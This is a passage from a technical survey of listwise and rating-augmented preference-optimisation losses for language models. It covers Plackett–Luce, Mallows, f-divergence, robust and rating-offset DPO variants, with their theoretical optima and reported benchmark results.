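*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses two ways of estimating a reward from rankings, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that judges follow the Plackett–Luce model. One estimator maximises the probability of the full ranking. The other splits the ranking into pairs and treats them as independent, as InstructGPT's reward-model loss does. Both converge to the true reward as data accumulate, but with enough data the full-ranking estimate has lower variance.

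The variance formulas behind this theorem quantify the loss in simple cases. If all the answers are equally good and each has its own score, splitting requires about 6% more rankings to reach the same precision when each ranking has four answers, and about 14% more when each has nine. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, which used up to 500 rankings, the full-ranking estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four.

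This theory avoids the degenerate optimum by capping the size of the reward's weights. A good reward estimate still doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which picking the answer with the highest estimated reward gives, on average, a reward at least 0.1 below the best, however much data there is. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate fixes this. They see penalties that keep the policy near its starting point as a practical way to get a similar effect.

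Experiments on language models are less consistent than the theory. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the top two places in rankings of five answers. With a Plackett–Luce loss that stops after two choices, the model won 35.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems. It won 32.6% with DPO on one pair per prompt, but 29.6% with DPO on all seven pairs implied by the same data. Overfitting may partly explain why using all the pairs did worse, since the best answer appears in four of them. InstructGPT's developers saw such overfitting when they shuffled pairs that came from the same ranking.

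*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reported a different result with a 770-million-parameter policy. Training on all the pairs in a list worked better than sampling one pair at a time, and the Plackett–Luce loss did not beat pairwise DPO.

Real rankings contain errors and near-ties. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by having a language model add one error at a time to a correct video caption, which makes the true order certain. Plackett–Luce training gave the best results, but the margins were small. On one dataset, the relevance score of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 6.72 out of 10 before training to 7.57 with DPO and 7.67 with Plackett–Luce on the full ranking. DPO used only the top two captions, but a loss that used the whole chain and ignored the order below first place also scored 7.57, so that order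 accounts for about 0.1 points. All three methods included a small next-token loss to prevent "generation collapse", a safeguard that the ranking losses lack.

### Early list methods

Preference Ranking Optimization, one of the first methods of this kind, has no reference policy. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies the Plackett–Luce formula to each answer's average log-probability per token and adds a supervised loss on the best answer. The supervised loss counters likelihood displacement by keeping the best answer from losing probability. No term does this for the other answers, and for a single list the total loss is lowest when the policy always writes the best answer.

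Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on dialogue data and scored it with a reward model not used in training. With two answers per prompt, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) scored 55.4 and DPO scored 52.8. When they added a third answer from Alpaca, a weak chat model, DPO led 59.3 to 58.7. When the third answer came from ChatGPT instead, PRO led 68.0 to 64.1. The source of the extra answer therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of loss.

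Liu and colleagues object that the Plackett–Luce loss ignores ratings. It treats a list with ratings of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one with ratings of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their own method, LiPO-λ, goes back to pairs but multiplies the DPO loss of each pair by

| G_i − G_j | · | 1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j) |

where G is 2^rating − 1 and τ is the answer's position in the policy's current ordering. For the same positions, the top and bottom answers of the first list get 50 times the weight of those in the second. The second factor is largest near the top of the list, so training concentrates on getting the best answers right. (Softmax targets over the list are another way to use the ratings.)

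In Liu and colleagues' experiments on summaries and dialogue, LiPO-λ beat both pairwise and Plackett–Luce DPO and kept improving as the lists grew. The weights change how quickly each gap widens, but every term is still a DPO loss times a positive number, so the gaps that minimise the loss are still infinite.

### Models that use only positions

Tang and Feng take the opposite approach and discard distances altogether. Their best method uses a Mallows model, which assumes one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it. With the measure of difference they choose, the probability that a judge picks a given answer from a list of n is

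φ^m / (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1))

where m is the number of better answers in the list and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how noisy the judges are. At φ = 0.5, a judge picks the best of four answers 53% of the time and the others 27%, 13% and 7%. In a comparison of two, the better answer wins two times in three, whether it is much better or only slightly better.

If a judge chooses answer w, the exact loss is −log φ times the number of answers that the policy scores above w. A count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth version:

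−log φ · Σ σ(s_i − s_w)

For a single pair with implicit reward gap h, a training step then has a weight proportional to σ(h) · σ(−h). This product is 0.25 at h = 0 and 0.007 at both h = 5 and h = −5, whereas DPO's weight at h = −5 is 0.993. Labels that the policy strongly contradicts therefore have almost no influence, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also makes it harder for correct labels to fix the policy's mistakes.

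Any policy that orders the answers correctly minimises the exact count, so widening the gaps further does not reduce it. Smoothing the count makes the optimum worse, because the smooth loss keeps falling as the gap h grows, even when judges disagree. With a 70% vote for A, the average smooth loss is proportional to 0.7 − 0.4 · σ(h), which is lowest at an infinite gap. DPO's loss on the same votes is lowest at h ≈ 0.85.

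On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the win rates were:

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

The Mallows loss with top-two data beat DPO by almost 13 points on raw AlpacaEval but by less than one point on the length-controlled measure, so much of the gain probably comes from longer answers. On Gemma-2-9B-it, it scored 55.6% on the length-controlled measure, compared with 58.0% for DPO.

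Longer rankings didn't clearly help. With five answers, the raw AlpacaEval score was 51.2% for the best answer alone, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the full order, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places are harder to judge and so add noise.

### Two distributions built from ranks

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, do not model how a judge produces a ranking. They use it to build two distributions, one of preferred answers and one of less-preferred answers, and train the policy's implicit reward to tell them apart. The measure of separation is an f-divergence, which averages some function f of the ratio between two distributions. The KL divergence and total variation are both examples. The method is called ranked f-divergence preference optimization, and it works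 as follows for a list of k answers:

1. Draw a rank i from 1 to k − 1, with probability proportional to k − i. The answer at that rank is a sample of preferred answers.
2. Draw a lower rank j, with probability proportional to j − i. The answer there is a sample of less-preferred answers.

For the ranking A, B, C, D, this gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of preferred samples, P | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
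| Share of less-preferred samples, N | 0% | 8% | 28% | 64% |
| Ratio, P/N | Infinite | 4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each choice of f gives a loss. The two that worked best are

Reverse KL: Σ ( P_i · exp(−s_i) + N_i · s_i )

Total variation: ½ · Σ ( N_i − P_i ) · σ(s_i)

In the reverse-KL loss, an answer that appears in both distributions has a finite optimal implicit reward, log(P/N), which is 1.39 for B and −0.51 for C. But D is never a preferred sample, so its term is 0.64 · s, which falls without limit as D's probability goes to zero. The gradient of this term with respect to s is constant, whereas DPO's gradient on a losing answer shrinks as the gap widens. The total-variation loss is bounded, but it pushes A and B up and C and D down at every value of s. A single hard ranking therefore gives both losses a degenerate optimum.

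The theory assumes more varied data, in which the same answer is compared with different competitors and appears at different ranks. With lists of two, an answer that beats 80% of the candidates is the preferred sample in 80% of its appearances and the less-preferred one in 20%, so its ratio is 4. Reverse KL then has a finite target for every answer that sometimes wins and sometimes loses, whereas total variation gives an infinite reward to every answer with a ratio above 1. Real datasets usually have one list per prompt, so each answer appears at only one rank.

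These losses also depend on each implicit reward separately, whereas DPO and Plackett–Luce use only the differences between them. If a preferred answer loses probability, its reverse-KL term grows exponentially, which should limit likelihood displacement. This protection is weak when β is small. At β = 0.1, an answer must become 22,000 times less likely before its term grows by a factor of 2.7.

### The rank-order theorem

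Haldar and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, a better answer never has a lower implicit reward than a worse one. The theorem requires weights under which higher ranks count relatively more as preferred samples, and the weights above meet this condition. It also assumes that some policy can give every answer its ideal implicit reward at once, which is a strong assumption because the level of each reward matters. For example, if two answers each have a reference probability of 50% and their ratios are 4 and 0.25, the reverse-KL targets at β = 1 would give them probabilities of 200% and 12.5%.

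For the policy's probabilities to follow the ranking as well, β must be small enough to overcome the reference policy's own preferences. Let Δ be the gap between the ideal implicit rewards of two adjacent answers. If the reference makes the worse answer more likely, let b be the logarithm of how many times more likely it is. The condition is

β ≤ Δ / b

for every such pair on every prompt. B and C have ideal rewards of 1.39 and −0.51, so Δ is 1.90. If the reference writes C ten times as often as B, then b is 2.30 and β can be at most 0.82. If two answers are almost equally good, with a Δ of 0.01, the same bias requires a β below 0.005.

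Length makes the condition much stricter, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. Suppose a good answer has 200 tokens, a poor one has 20, and the reference gives each token an average log-probability of −1. Then b is 180, and even a Δ of 1.90 requires β to be about 0.01 or less. Haldar and colleagues trained with β = 0.1. To test whether the policy followed the ranking, they used the average log-probability per token, which the theorem does not cover.

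A β small enough to preserve the ranking can also cause diversity collapse. With the same ideal rewards and the tenfold bias towards C, a policy at β = 0.1 would generate B 17 million times as often as C. The theorem guarantees the order of the answers but does not limit the ratio between their probabilities.

### Ranking accuracy and win rates

For the experiments, four instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters supplied five answers to each prompt, with one model answering twice at different sampling settings, and a reward model ranked the answers. Haldar and colleagues discarded every list with a tie or with adjacent scores less than 0.5 apart. This left 2,279 of the original 4,000 prompts, 1,675 of them for training. They trained base models that had not had instruction tuning, then measured how well the trained models' likelihoods reproduced the rankings of new lists. The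 table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on all pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| Total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| Reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

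Plackett–Luce DPO and pairwise DPO ran for the same number of training steps. Plackett–Luce DPO, which uses the full ranking, did slightly better at every model size, although for the 1.5-billion-parameter model the difference was no larger than its likely error across five training runs.

The two divergence losses did better than Plackett–Luce, but the other four that Haldar and colleagues tried did worse on the smallest model, scoring between 0.093 and 0.105. Jensen–Shannon, one of these four, scored 0.104, against 0.165 for reverse KL. Both have the same ideal implicit rewards, so the difference must come from the path of training.

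A higher correlation also didn't always mean that a model was better at identifying the best answer. The 7-billion-parameter model identified it 29.3% of the time before training, 30.5% after Plackett–Luce training and 28.4% after total-variation training.

Haldar and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini compare the trained models' AlpacaEval answers with those of the same model before training:

| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
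|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| Reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| Total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

Total variation performed best on three of the four models, even though its optimum is more extreme than that of the other divergence loss. Training lasted one pass over the data, about 105 updates, so the policy probably stopped far from that optimum.

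The win rates were measured against a weak opponent. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model replied with an unrelated question about a former soldier. A model can beat such an opponent just by learning to answer the question, which may explain why the gains were largest on small models. On Llama 8B, the largest model in this test, most scores were within about two points of 50%, which is roughly the sampling error for 805 prompts. The win rates are also not corrected for length, and the table does not include pairwise DPO.

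Sample outputs suggest that the Plackett–Luce model had a more basic problem. On the same question about dogs, it repeated the prompt and then a single token until it reached the length limit, while the reverse-KL and total-variation models both named the chihuahua. This fits the idea that a loss based only on differences lets probability shift to text outside the data. However, a few selected examples can't establish this, and the reverse-KL model also repeated itself on another question.

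The filtered data favour methods that use every rank. In this study, ranking more answers improved both the correlation and the recognition of the best answer, whereas Tang and Feng saw no clear benefit from longer rankings. Clear gaps between ranks probably explain the difference. Before filtering, the smallest of the four answering models came last on 80% of prompts, so a policy could learn much of the order by recognising that model's answers. Human rankings of similar answers would be a harder test.

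### Guarding against wrong rankings

Instead of filtering out doubtful rankings, a loss can allow for them. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, assume that a share ρ of the probability may belong to some other ranking of the same answers, and train against the worst one:

(1 − ρ) · loss(recorded ranking) + ρ · loss(worst ranking)

Both terms use the Plackett–Luce loss. A list of ten answers has 3.6 million possible rankings, but Wu and colleagues prove that the worst one always orders the answers from lowest implicit reward to highest, so it can be found by sorting.

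The second term gives the loss a finite optimum, because as the gaps widen, the worst ranking becomes less likely and its loss grows without limit. For a pair, this is conservative DPO with a fixed soft label of 1 − ρ, as long as the policy agrees with the recorded order. At ρ = 0.1, the best implicit reward gap for a pair is 2.2. For a list of three, the best gaps are about 1.6 between first and second and 2.3 between second and third. At β = 0.1, however, a gap of 2.2 still makes one answer several billion times as likely as another that was equally likely at the start. The loss still depends only on differences between implicit rewards, so it also permits likelihood displacement.

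In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the robust loss largely preserved performance when the rankings were clean and helped most when the top places contained severe errors. When the policy generated its own lists and a reward model ranked them, it also made larger lists more reliable and improved scores from the reward model and GPT-4.

### Groups that disagree

A robust loss treats an unusual ranking as a possible error, but the ranking may be the sincere view of a minority. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate Plackett–Luce model and policy for each of several groups at once. Training alternates between estimating which group each ranking came from and updating each group's policy on the rankings that probably belong to that group.

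Short rankings can't reveal the groups of judges. Suppose half the judges rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each judge sees only two or three of the answers, the data look exactly the same as if the two groups' rankings were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The data show that half the judges prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether these are the same judges. In general, separating k groups requires rankings of at least 2k answers, so pairs are never enough.

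Few datasets have such long rankings. Li and colleagues lengthen them by generating extra answers with the base model and placing these, unranked, below the judged ones. The extra information therefore comes from assuming that the generated answers are worse, not from judges. When they checked this assumption with ranking models trained on UltraFeedback, over 81% of the generated answers scored below the existing ones. They report average gains of 43.7% in assigning rankings to groups and 15.2% in predicting rankings, compared with a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture of pairwise models. On UltraFeedback, the groups were criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness rather than people.

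Separate policies prevent the majority's ranking from overriding the minority's, a failure Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. But each group's loss is still the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss, so if the group's members agree on a ranking, their policy has the same degenerate optimum as before, in which every answer below first place has probability zero.

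## Rating gaps added to preference pairs

Rankings and hard labels show which answer is better, but not whether either is good. "A beats B" can describe two good answers, two bad ones, or one of each. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, argue that direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are justified only in the last case, because both methods push the two answers' probabilities apart. The policy should instead imitate both answers when both are good and avoid both when both are bad. The same ambiguity makes it hard to judge likelihood displacement, where the preferred answer loses probability during training. This is a bad sign if the answer was good, but perhaps a good sign if it was only the better of two bad ones.

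To fix this, they add the rating gap m to each comparison. On the blue-sky prompt, m is 8 for A over D and 1 for A over B. This resolves only part of the ambiguity, since answers rated 2 and 1 also have a gap of 1. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that their losses do not use the individual ratings.

### Ratings as a second reward

Their first method, Ratings DPO, takes the KL-regularised objective and adds the rating r̂ to the hidden reward r:

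E[ r(x, y) + (β/β₁) · r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The new constant β₁ expresses distrust of the ratings, so a smaller β₁ gives them more weight. The optimum has the usual form with one more term in the exponent:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β + r̂(x, y)/β₁ ) / Z(x)

Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio, minus (β/β₁) · r̂, plus β · log Z(x). In the difference between two answers, Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO, and the Bradley–Terry model turns what remains into the loss

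−log σ( h − (β/β₁) · m )

where h is the implicit reward gap. The rating gap has become an offset inside the sigmoid.

With a hard label, this loss has no finite optimum, because it keeps falling as h grows. The offset only keeps a pair's weight in training high for longer. At h = 5, that weight is 0.007 under DPO, 0.12 with an offset of 3 and 0.95 with an offset of 8. If a pair trains alone and h rises at a rate equal to this weight, then after 1,000 units of time h is 6.9 under DPO, 9.9 with an offset of 3 and 14.9 with an offset of 8. Pairs with larger rating gaps therefore reach a larger h, as intended, but h is still growing for every pair.

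If judges disagree about a pair and a share p of them prefers A, the best gap is finite:

h = log(p/(1 − p)) + (β/β₁) · m

A 70% vote with an offset of 1 gives 0.85 + 1 = 1.85. The loss adds the ratings to the votes, even though both may be evidence of the same difference in quality. If the ratings equal the true rewards, the exponent of the optimal policy becomes r · (1/β + 1/β₁), which is the ordinary optimum with an effective β of

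ββ₁ / (β + β₁)

With β = β₁ = 0.1, the effective β is 0.05. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the worse answer's probability falls from about 5 in 100,000 to about 2 in a billion. Accurate ratings therefore make diversity collapse more likely unless the developer raises β.

Viano and colleagues also derive Ratings IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with the squared loss (h − (β/β₁) · m − ½)². This loss is smallest when the gap h is ½ above the offset (β/β₁) · m, which is a finite value, so Ratings IPO is Distilled DPO with a shifted target.

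### Ratings as measurements of the same reward

The second method treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward gap. It assumes that, for a given pair, m is normally distributed around the true gap with variance V, and that the rating and the verdict are independent. The probability of observing both is then the Bradley–Terry probability times the normal density. Taking the negative logarithm, dropping constants and putting h in place of the true gap gives the loss of maximum-likelihood Ratings DPO:

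−log σ(h) + (m − h)² / (2V)

The first term is DPO's loss, and the second is Distilled DPO's loss with a weight that grows as the ratings become more reliable. The DPO term pushes h up with a force of σ(−h), which is never more than 1. The squared term pulls h back with a force of (h − m)/V, which grows without limit. They balance at

h = m + V · σ(−h)

which is always finite. For hard labels on three pairs of blue-sky answers, with β = β₁, the best implicit reward gaps are:

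| Loss | A over B (m = 1) | C over D (m = 3) | A over D (m = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Ratings DPO | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Ratings IPO | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Maximum-likelihood version, V = 1 | 1.23 | 3.05 | 8.00 |

Because the ratings and verdicts here measure the same reward, accurate ratings do not lower the effective β. But the protection does not extend to pairs without a rating, which contribute only the DPO term, so their best gap is again infinite. It also does not prevent likelihood displacement, even when every pair has a rating, because both terms depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

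### Two theorems on the value of ratings

Viano and colleagues prove a bound for each method on its shortfall, meaning how far the trained policy falls below the best one on the KL-regularised objective. Both theorems make these assumptions:

- True rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R.
- The two answers in each pair are independent draws from a single data policy.
- The set of policies that training can reach contains the KL-regularised optimum for every reward function in that range.
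- The data cover every policy in the set, as measured by a coefficient C. A policy that always gives an answer which the data policy writes once in a thousand times has a coefficient of 1,000, and C is the largest such value in the set.

For Ratings DPO, the shortfall is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√( C · min{ E_verdicts, E_ratings } )

E_ratings is the average squared difference between the rating gaps and the true reward gaps. E_verdicts is the error bound for learning from N verdicts alone and is proportional to R² · e^(4R)/N. Accurate ratings therefore improve the bound, while inaccurate ones worsen it by at most a constant factor.

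This holds only if β₁ equals β · E_ratings/E_verdicts, and a developer can't observe either error. Setting β₁ this way also weakens regularisation as the ratings improve. If E_ratings is a ninth of E_verdicts, β₁ is β/9 and the effective β is a tenth of β. With perfect ratings the effective β is zero, so the KL penalty disappears. The theorem measures the shortfall at this lower strength. Because the theorem holds for any β, a developer could start with a larger β, but the paper's practical advice is to keep a default such as β = 0.1 and adjust β₁.

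The theorem also restricts training to policies for which h minus the offset lies between −R and R on every pair. The loss alone has no finite optimum, but this restriction gives it one. Viano and colleagues ran their main experiments without the restriction. Adding a penalty that encourages it slightly improved two of their three main models and made the third slightly worse, and they regard it as optional.

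For the maximum-likelihood version, training must keep h itself between −R and R, and the ratings must satisfy the independence and normality assumptions. The bound is then, up to logarithmic factors,

√( C · min{ e^R · R², R² + V } · log(|Π|/δ) / N )

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set and δ is the chance that the bound fails. At R = 5 and V = 1, e^R · R² is about 3,710 and R² + V is 26, so reaching the same bound takes about 143 times fewer pairs. (The lemma behind the theorem has e^(4R) in place of e^R, which would make the contrast far larger.)

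The exponential appears because verdicts carry little information about large reward differences. An answer with a reward advantage of 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one with an advantage of 6 wins 99.8%. In 400 comparisons the first would lose about three times and the second about once, so telling them apart takes many verdicts. One reasonably accurate rating gap shows the difference directly. The same proof technique gives Distilled DPO a bound that also contains R² + V, so the exponential gain comes from having ratings, not from combining them with verdicts.

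These are upper bounds, so they don't show that DPO needs 143 times as much data in practice. The ratings must also be on the right scale, so that a gap of 3 points means 95% of judges prefer the higher-rated answer. Coverage is the hardest assumption to meet with language models. If training moves probability to answers that the data policy almost never writes, C becomes enormous and the bound is useless, so neither theorem rules out likelihood displacement. If the reference policy also wrote the training answers, adding a chi-squared penalty would mean that the data only had to cover the best policy. However, Viano and colleagues found that the penalty could make training numerically unstable.

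### Tests on UltraFeedback

The experiments used UltraFeedback, with ratings from GPT-4, and started from fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Ratings DPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and came second or third in the others. The maximum-likelihood version did best on AlpacaEval with Zephyr and Mistral. The experiments also tested DPO, IPO, Distilled DPO, SimPO (which drops the reference policy and corrects for length), and two other methods that combine ratings with verdicts. One of these, Nvidia's reward-aware preference optimisation, did best on AlpacaEval with Llama.

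The results depend heavily on β₁ and V. Viano and colleagues tried five values of each on Zephyr-7B with β = 0.1. For Ratings DPO on AlpacaEval, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.5 points, they obtained:

| β₁ | Offset per rating point | Effective β if ratings are accurate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 11.7% |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.050 | 23.4% |
| 1/40 | 4 | 0.020 | 17.8% |
| 1/100 | 10 | 0.009 | 16.0% |
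| 1/125 | 12.5 | 0.007 | 15.2% |

The starting model scored 15.1%. At β₁ = 1 the offset is so small that the loss is close to plain DPO, yet training made the model worse. DPO may therefore have run at poor settings, and if so, better tuning would narrow the gap. The team used the best values from this search for all three models, and for Zephyr they tuned on one of the two benchmarks they later reported.

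The maximum-likelihood version was even more sensitive to V. Its win rate was 2.4% at V = 1, 23.5% at V = 1/100 and 19.6% at V = 1/200. When the rating agrees with the verdict, the optimal implicit reward gaps at V = 1 and V = 1/100 differ by at most about 0.4, so the optimum alone can't explain a tenfold difference in win rate, and the path of training must matter too. At V = 1/100, the optimum is within 0.005 of Distilled DPO's, but the maximum-likelihood version still did better on average, perhaps because Distilled DPO trained at a tenth of the learning rate.

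The team also tested the effect of corrupted ratings. For Llama-3.1-8B, they swapped the two answers' ratings in 0%, 10% or 30% of pairs. Ratings DPO was almost unaffected at β₁ = 1/10 but worsened quickly at β₁ = 1/40. When they added Gaussian noise to the ratings, the two settings performed similarly at low noise, but β₁ = 1/10 performed better at high noise.

The form of the loss helps to explain this robustness. A swapped rating makes the offset negative, which reduces the pair's weight but can't reverse its direction. With a rating gap of 3, the initial weight of a swapped pair is 0.05 at β₁ = 1/10 and about six in a million at β₁ = 1/40, which effectively removes the pair from the dataset. In the maximum-likelihood version, however, the same swap at V = 1/100 sets a target of about −3, which favours the wrong answer. The corruption tests covered only Ratings DPO.

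The maximum-likelihood version has an advantage when ratings are missing, since it can use DPO's term alone for unrated pairs, while Ratings DPO would first need a model to estimate them. The maximum-likelihood version still beat DPO on Mistral-7B when only half the pairs had ratings.

Gains were larger on SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, where Ratings DPO beat the starting model more than 90% of the time. The best β₁ for the largest of these was 0.005, a twentieth of the value chosen for Zephyr. Viano and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain why model size should change how much to trust the same ratings.

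In all of these tests, models supply the ratings and judge the results. UltraFeedback's verdicts and ratings also come from the same source, as the paper acknowledges in its proofs, so the maximum-likelihood version's independence assumption does not hold. Human ratings that sometimes contradict human verdicts would be a harder and more relevant test.

### Earlier offsets

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) had already proposed a more general form of the Ratings DPO loss, −log σ(h − Δ), where Δ is an increasing function of the score gap. Ratings DPO is the case in which Δ is proportional to the rating gap. The paper derives the general loss by adding Gumbel noise to each implicit reward. The probability that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's is then σ(h), which is the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability that it does so by more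 than Δ is σ(h − Δ).

Amini and colleagues preferred Δ = log m, which turns the loss into

log( 1 + m · e^(−h) )

A rating gap of 8 then gives an offset of 2.1 instead of 8, and gaps below 1 give negative offsets, so near-ties count for less than in DPO. The best h is still infinite. On film reviews written by GPT2-Large, the logarithmic offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while the unscaled offset reached the same reward at a divergence of about 1. Multiplying the offset by a larger constant also tended to raise both the reward and the divergence. This fits the lower effective β of Ratings DPO, which uses unscaled gaps.

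The offset helped most when data were scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, it cut the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's output by almost half, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were closer. The one test with human ratings, which used summaries rated on a seven-point scale, was less conclusive. The offset version beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

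### Asking which preference is stronger

Ratings are hard to use consistently, and two people who agree on the better answer may still give different scores. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid scores by showing a judge two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the policy's current gap on the weaker pair becomes the offset for the stronger one:

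−log σ( h_strong − h_weak )

Training treats h_weak as a fixed number, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The basic version was unstable because both gaps can grow without limit. Chittepu and colleagues therefore clip the offset to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The clipping does not limit h_strong, so the optimum is still infinite.

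They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B with UltraFeedback, first using the dataset's ratings to decide which preference was stronger, and then asking GPT-4.1 mini to decide for pairs drawn from a sample of 5,000 preferences. UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, compared each model with one trained by plain DPO:

| Training | Strength from ratings | Strength from GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
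| Offset of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Rating gap as a weight outside the sigmoid | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Rating gap as an offset | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Adaptive offset, random pairs of preferences | 62.4% | 62.2% |

Only the last row uses GPT-4.1 mini's judgements. The other methods in that column trained on the same 5,000 preferences with UltraFeedback's own labels.

The third row is Ratings DPO with β₁ = β, so it separately tests Viano and colleagues' loss. The results confirm that the offset helps, and suggest that a rating gap is more useful inside the sigmoid than as a weight on the whole loss. The advantage was smaller on AlpacaEval, where the length-controlled win rates in the first experiment were 11.7% for DPO, 12.4% for the rating-gap offset and 14.2% for the adaptive offset, with errors of 0.7 to 1.1 points.

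Results also depended on how preferences were paired for comparison. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger of the two, the policy's implicit rewards ranked the preferred answer higher in 80.0% of test pairs, compared with 71.1% for random pairing. But the policy generated worse answers, with an UltraRM win rate of 57.8%. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this version overfits to weak, noisy preferences. Random pairing gives such preferences less influence, because a weak preference is rarely the stronger of two, and only the stronger one receives a gradient.

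### Ratings that only select the pairs

A method can also use ratings to build its dataset and leave them out of the loss. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) prompt a model to solve each mathematics problem with eight strategies, such as working backwards. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gives each solution a utility between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. One round of DPO compares the best strategy's solution with the other seven. A second round compares solutions that use the same strategy, often an original and its corrected version.

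Mohsin and colleagues prove that, at DPO's optimum, the implicit reward gap equals the utility gap. The proof requires the better solution to win each comparison with probability σ(utility gap), which can't exceed 73% when utilities lie between 0 and 1. Their dataset instead always marks the solution with the higher utility as the winner. With these hard labels, the loss is ordinary DPO, and the gap that minimises it is infinite. Mohsin and colleagues report a close linear relation between implicit rewards and utilities after training, but this describes the point where training stopped, not the optimum.

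A second theorem shows that learning the order of K solutions takes on the order of K² · log K comparisons per problem but only K utilities, which is about 24 times fewer for K = 8. That comparison count applies when pairs are drawn at random with repeats. Comparing every pair of eight solutions once takes only 28 comparisons, and a sorting procedure takes fewer. In practice the method used 5,830 pairs, 2.2 times fewer than the 12,600 possible.

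The method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 64.2% to 69.8% on DeepMath and from 42.1% to 48.7% on HARDMath2. It scored 79.2% on the HumanEval programming test, compared with 76.1% for DPO with binary labels. The method uses the same loss as DPO, so these gains are evidence for choosing informative pairs and correcting flawed solutions, not for a better-regularised objective.

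### Reward-aware preference optimisation at Nvidia

Nvidia's method gives each pair a finite target without a separate DPO term. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as matching the implicit reward gap h to a scaled score gap ηm from a reward model. The original version measures the mismatch with a KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with probabilities σ(ηm) and σ(h).

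Apart from a constant, this is the conservative DPO loss with the soft label p = σ(ηm), which margin matching also uses. It is smallest when the gap h equals ηm. Sun and colleagues show that several other losses fit the same scheme. DPO gives every pair an infinite target. Conservative DPO with a fixed label gives every pair the same finite target, as does IPO, which uses a squared distance. The scheme also extends to more than two answers and to answers sampled during training. With one choice of distance, the sampled version becomes a form of REINFORCE.

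Viano and colleagues argue that reward-aware preference optimisation is hard to tune because its loss is not smooth. Conservative DPO's loss is smooth in h, so the difficulty probably has another cause, possibly the scale of the ratings. At η = 1, a rating gap of 8 gives a soft label of 99.97%, which has almost the same effect in training as a hard label.

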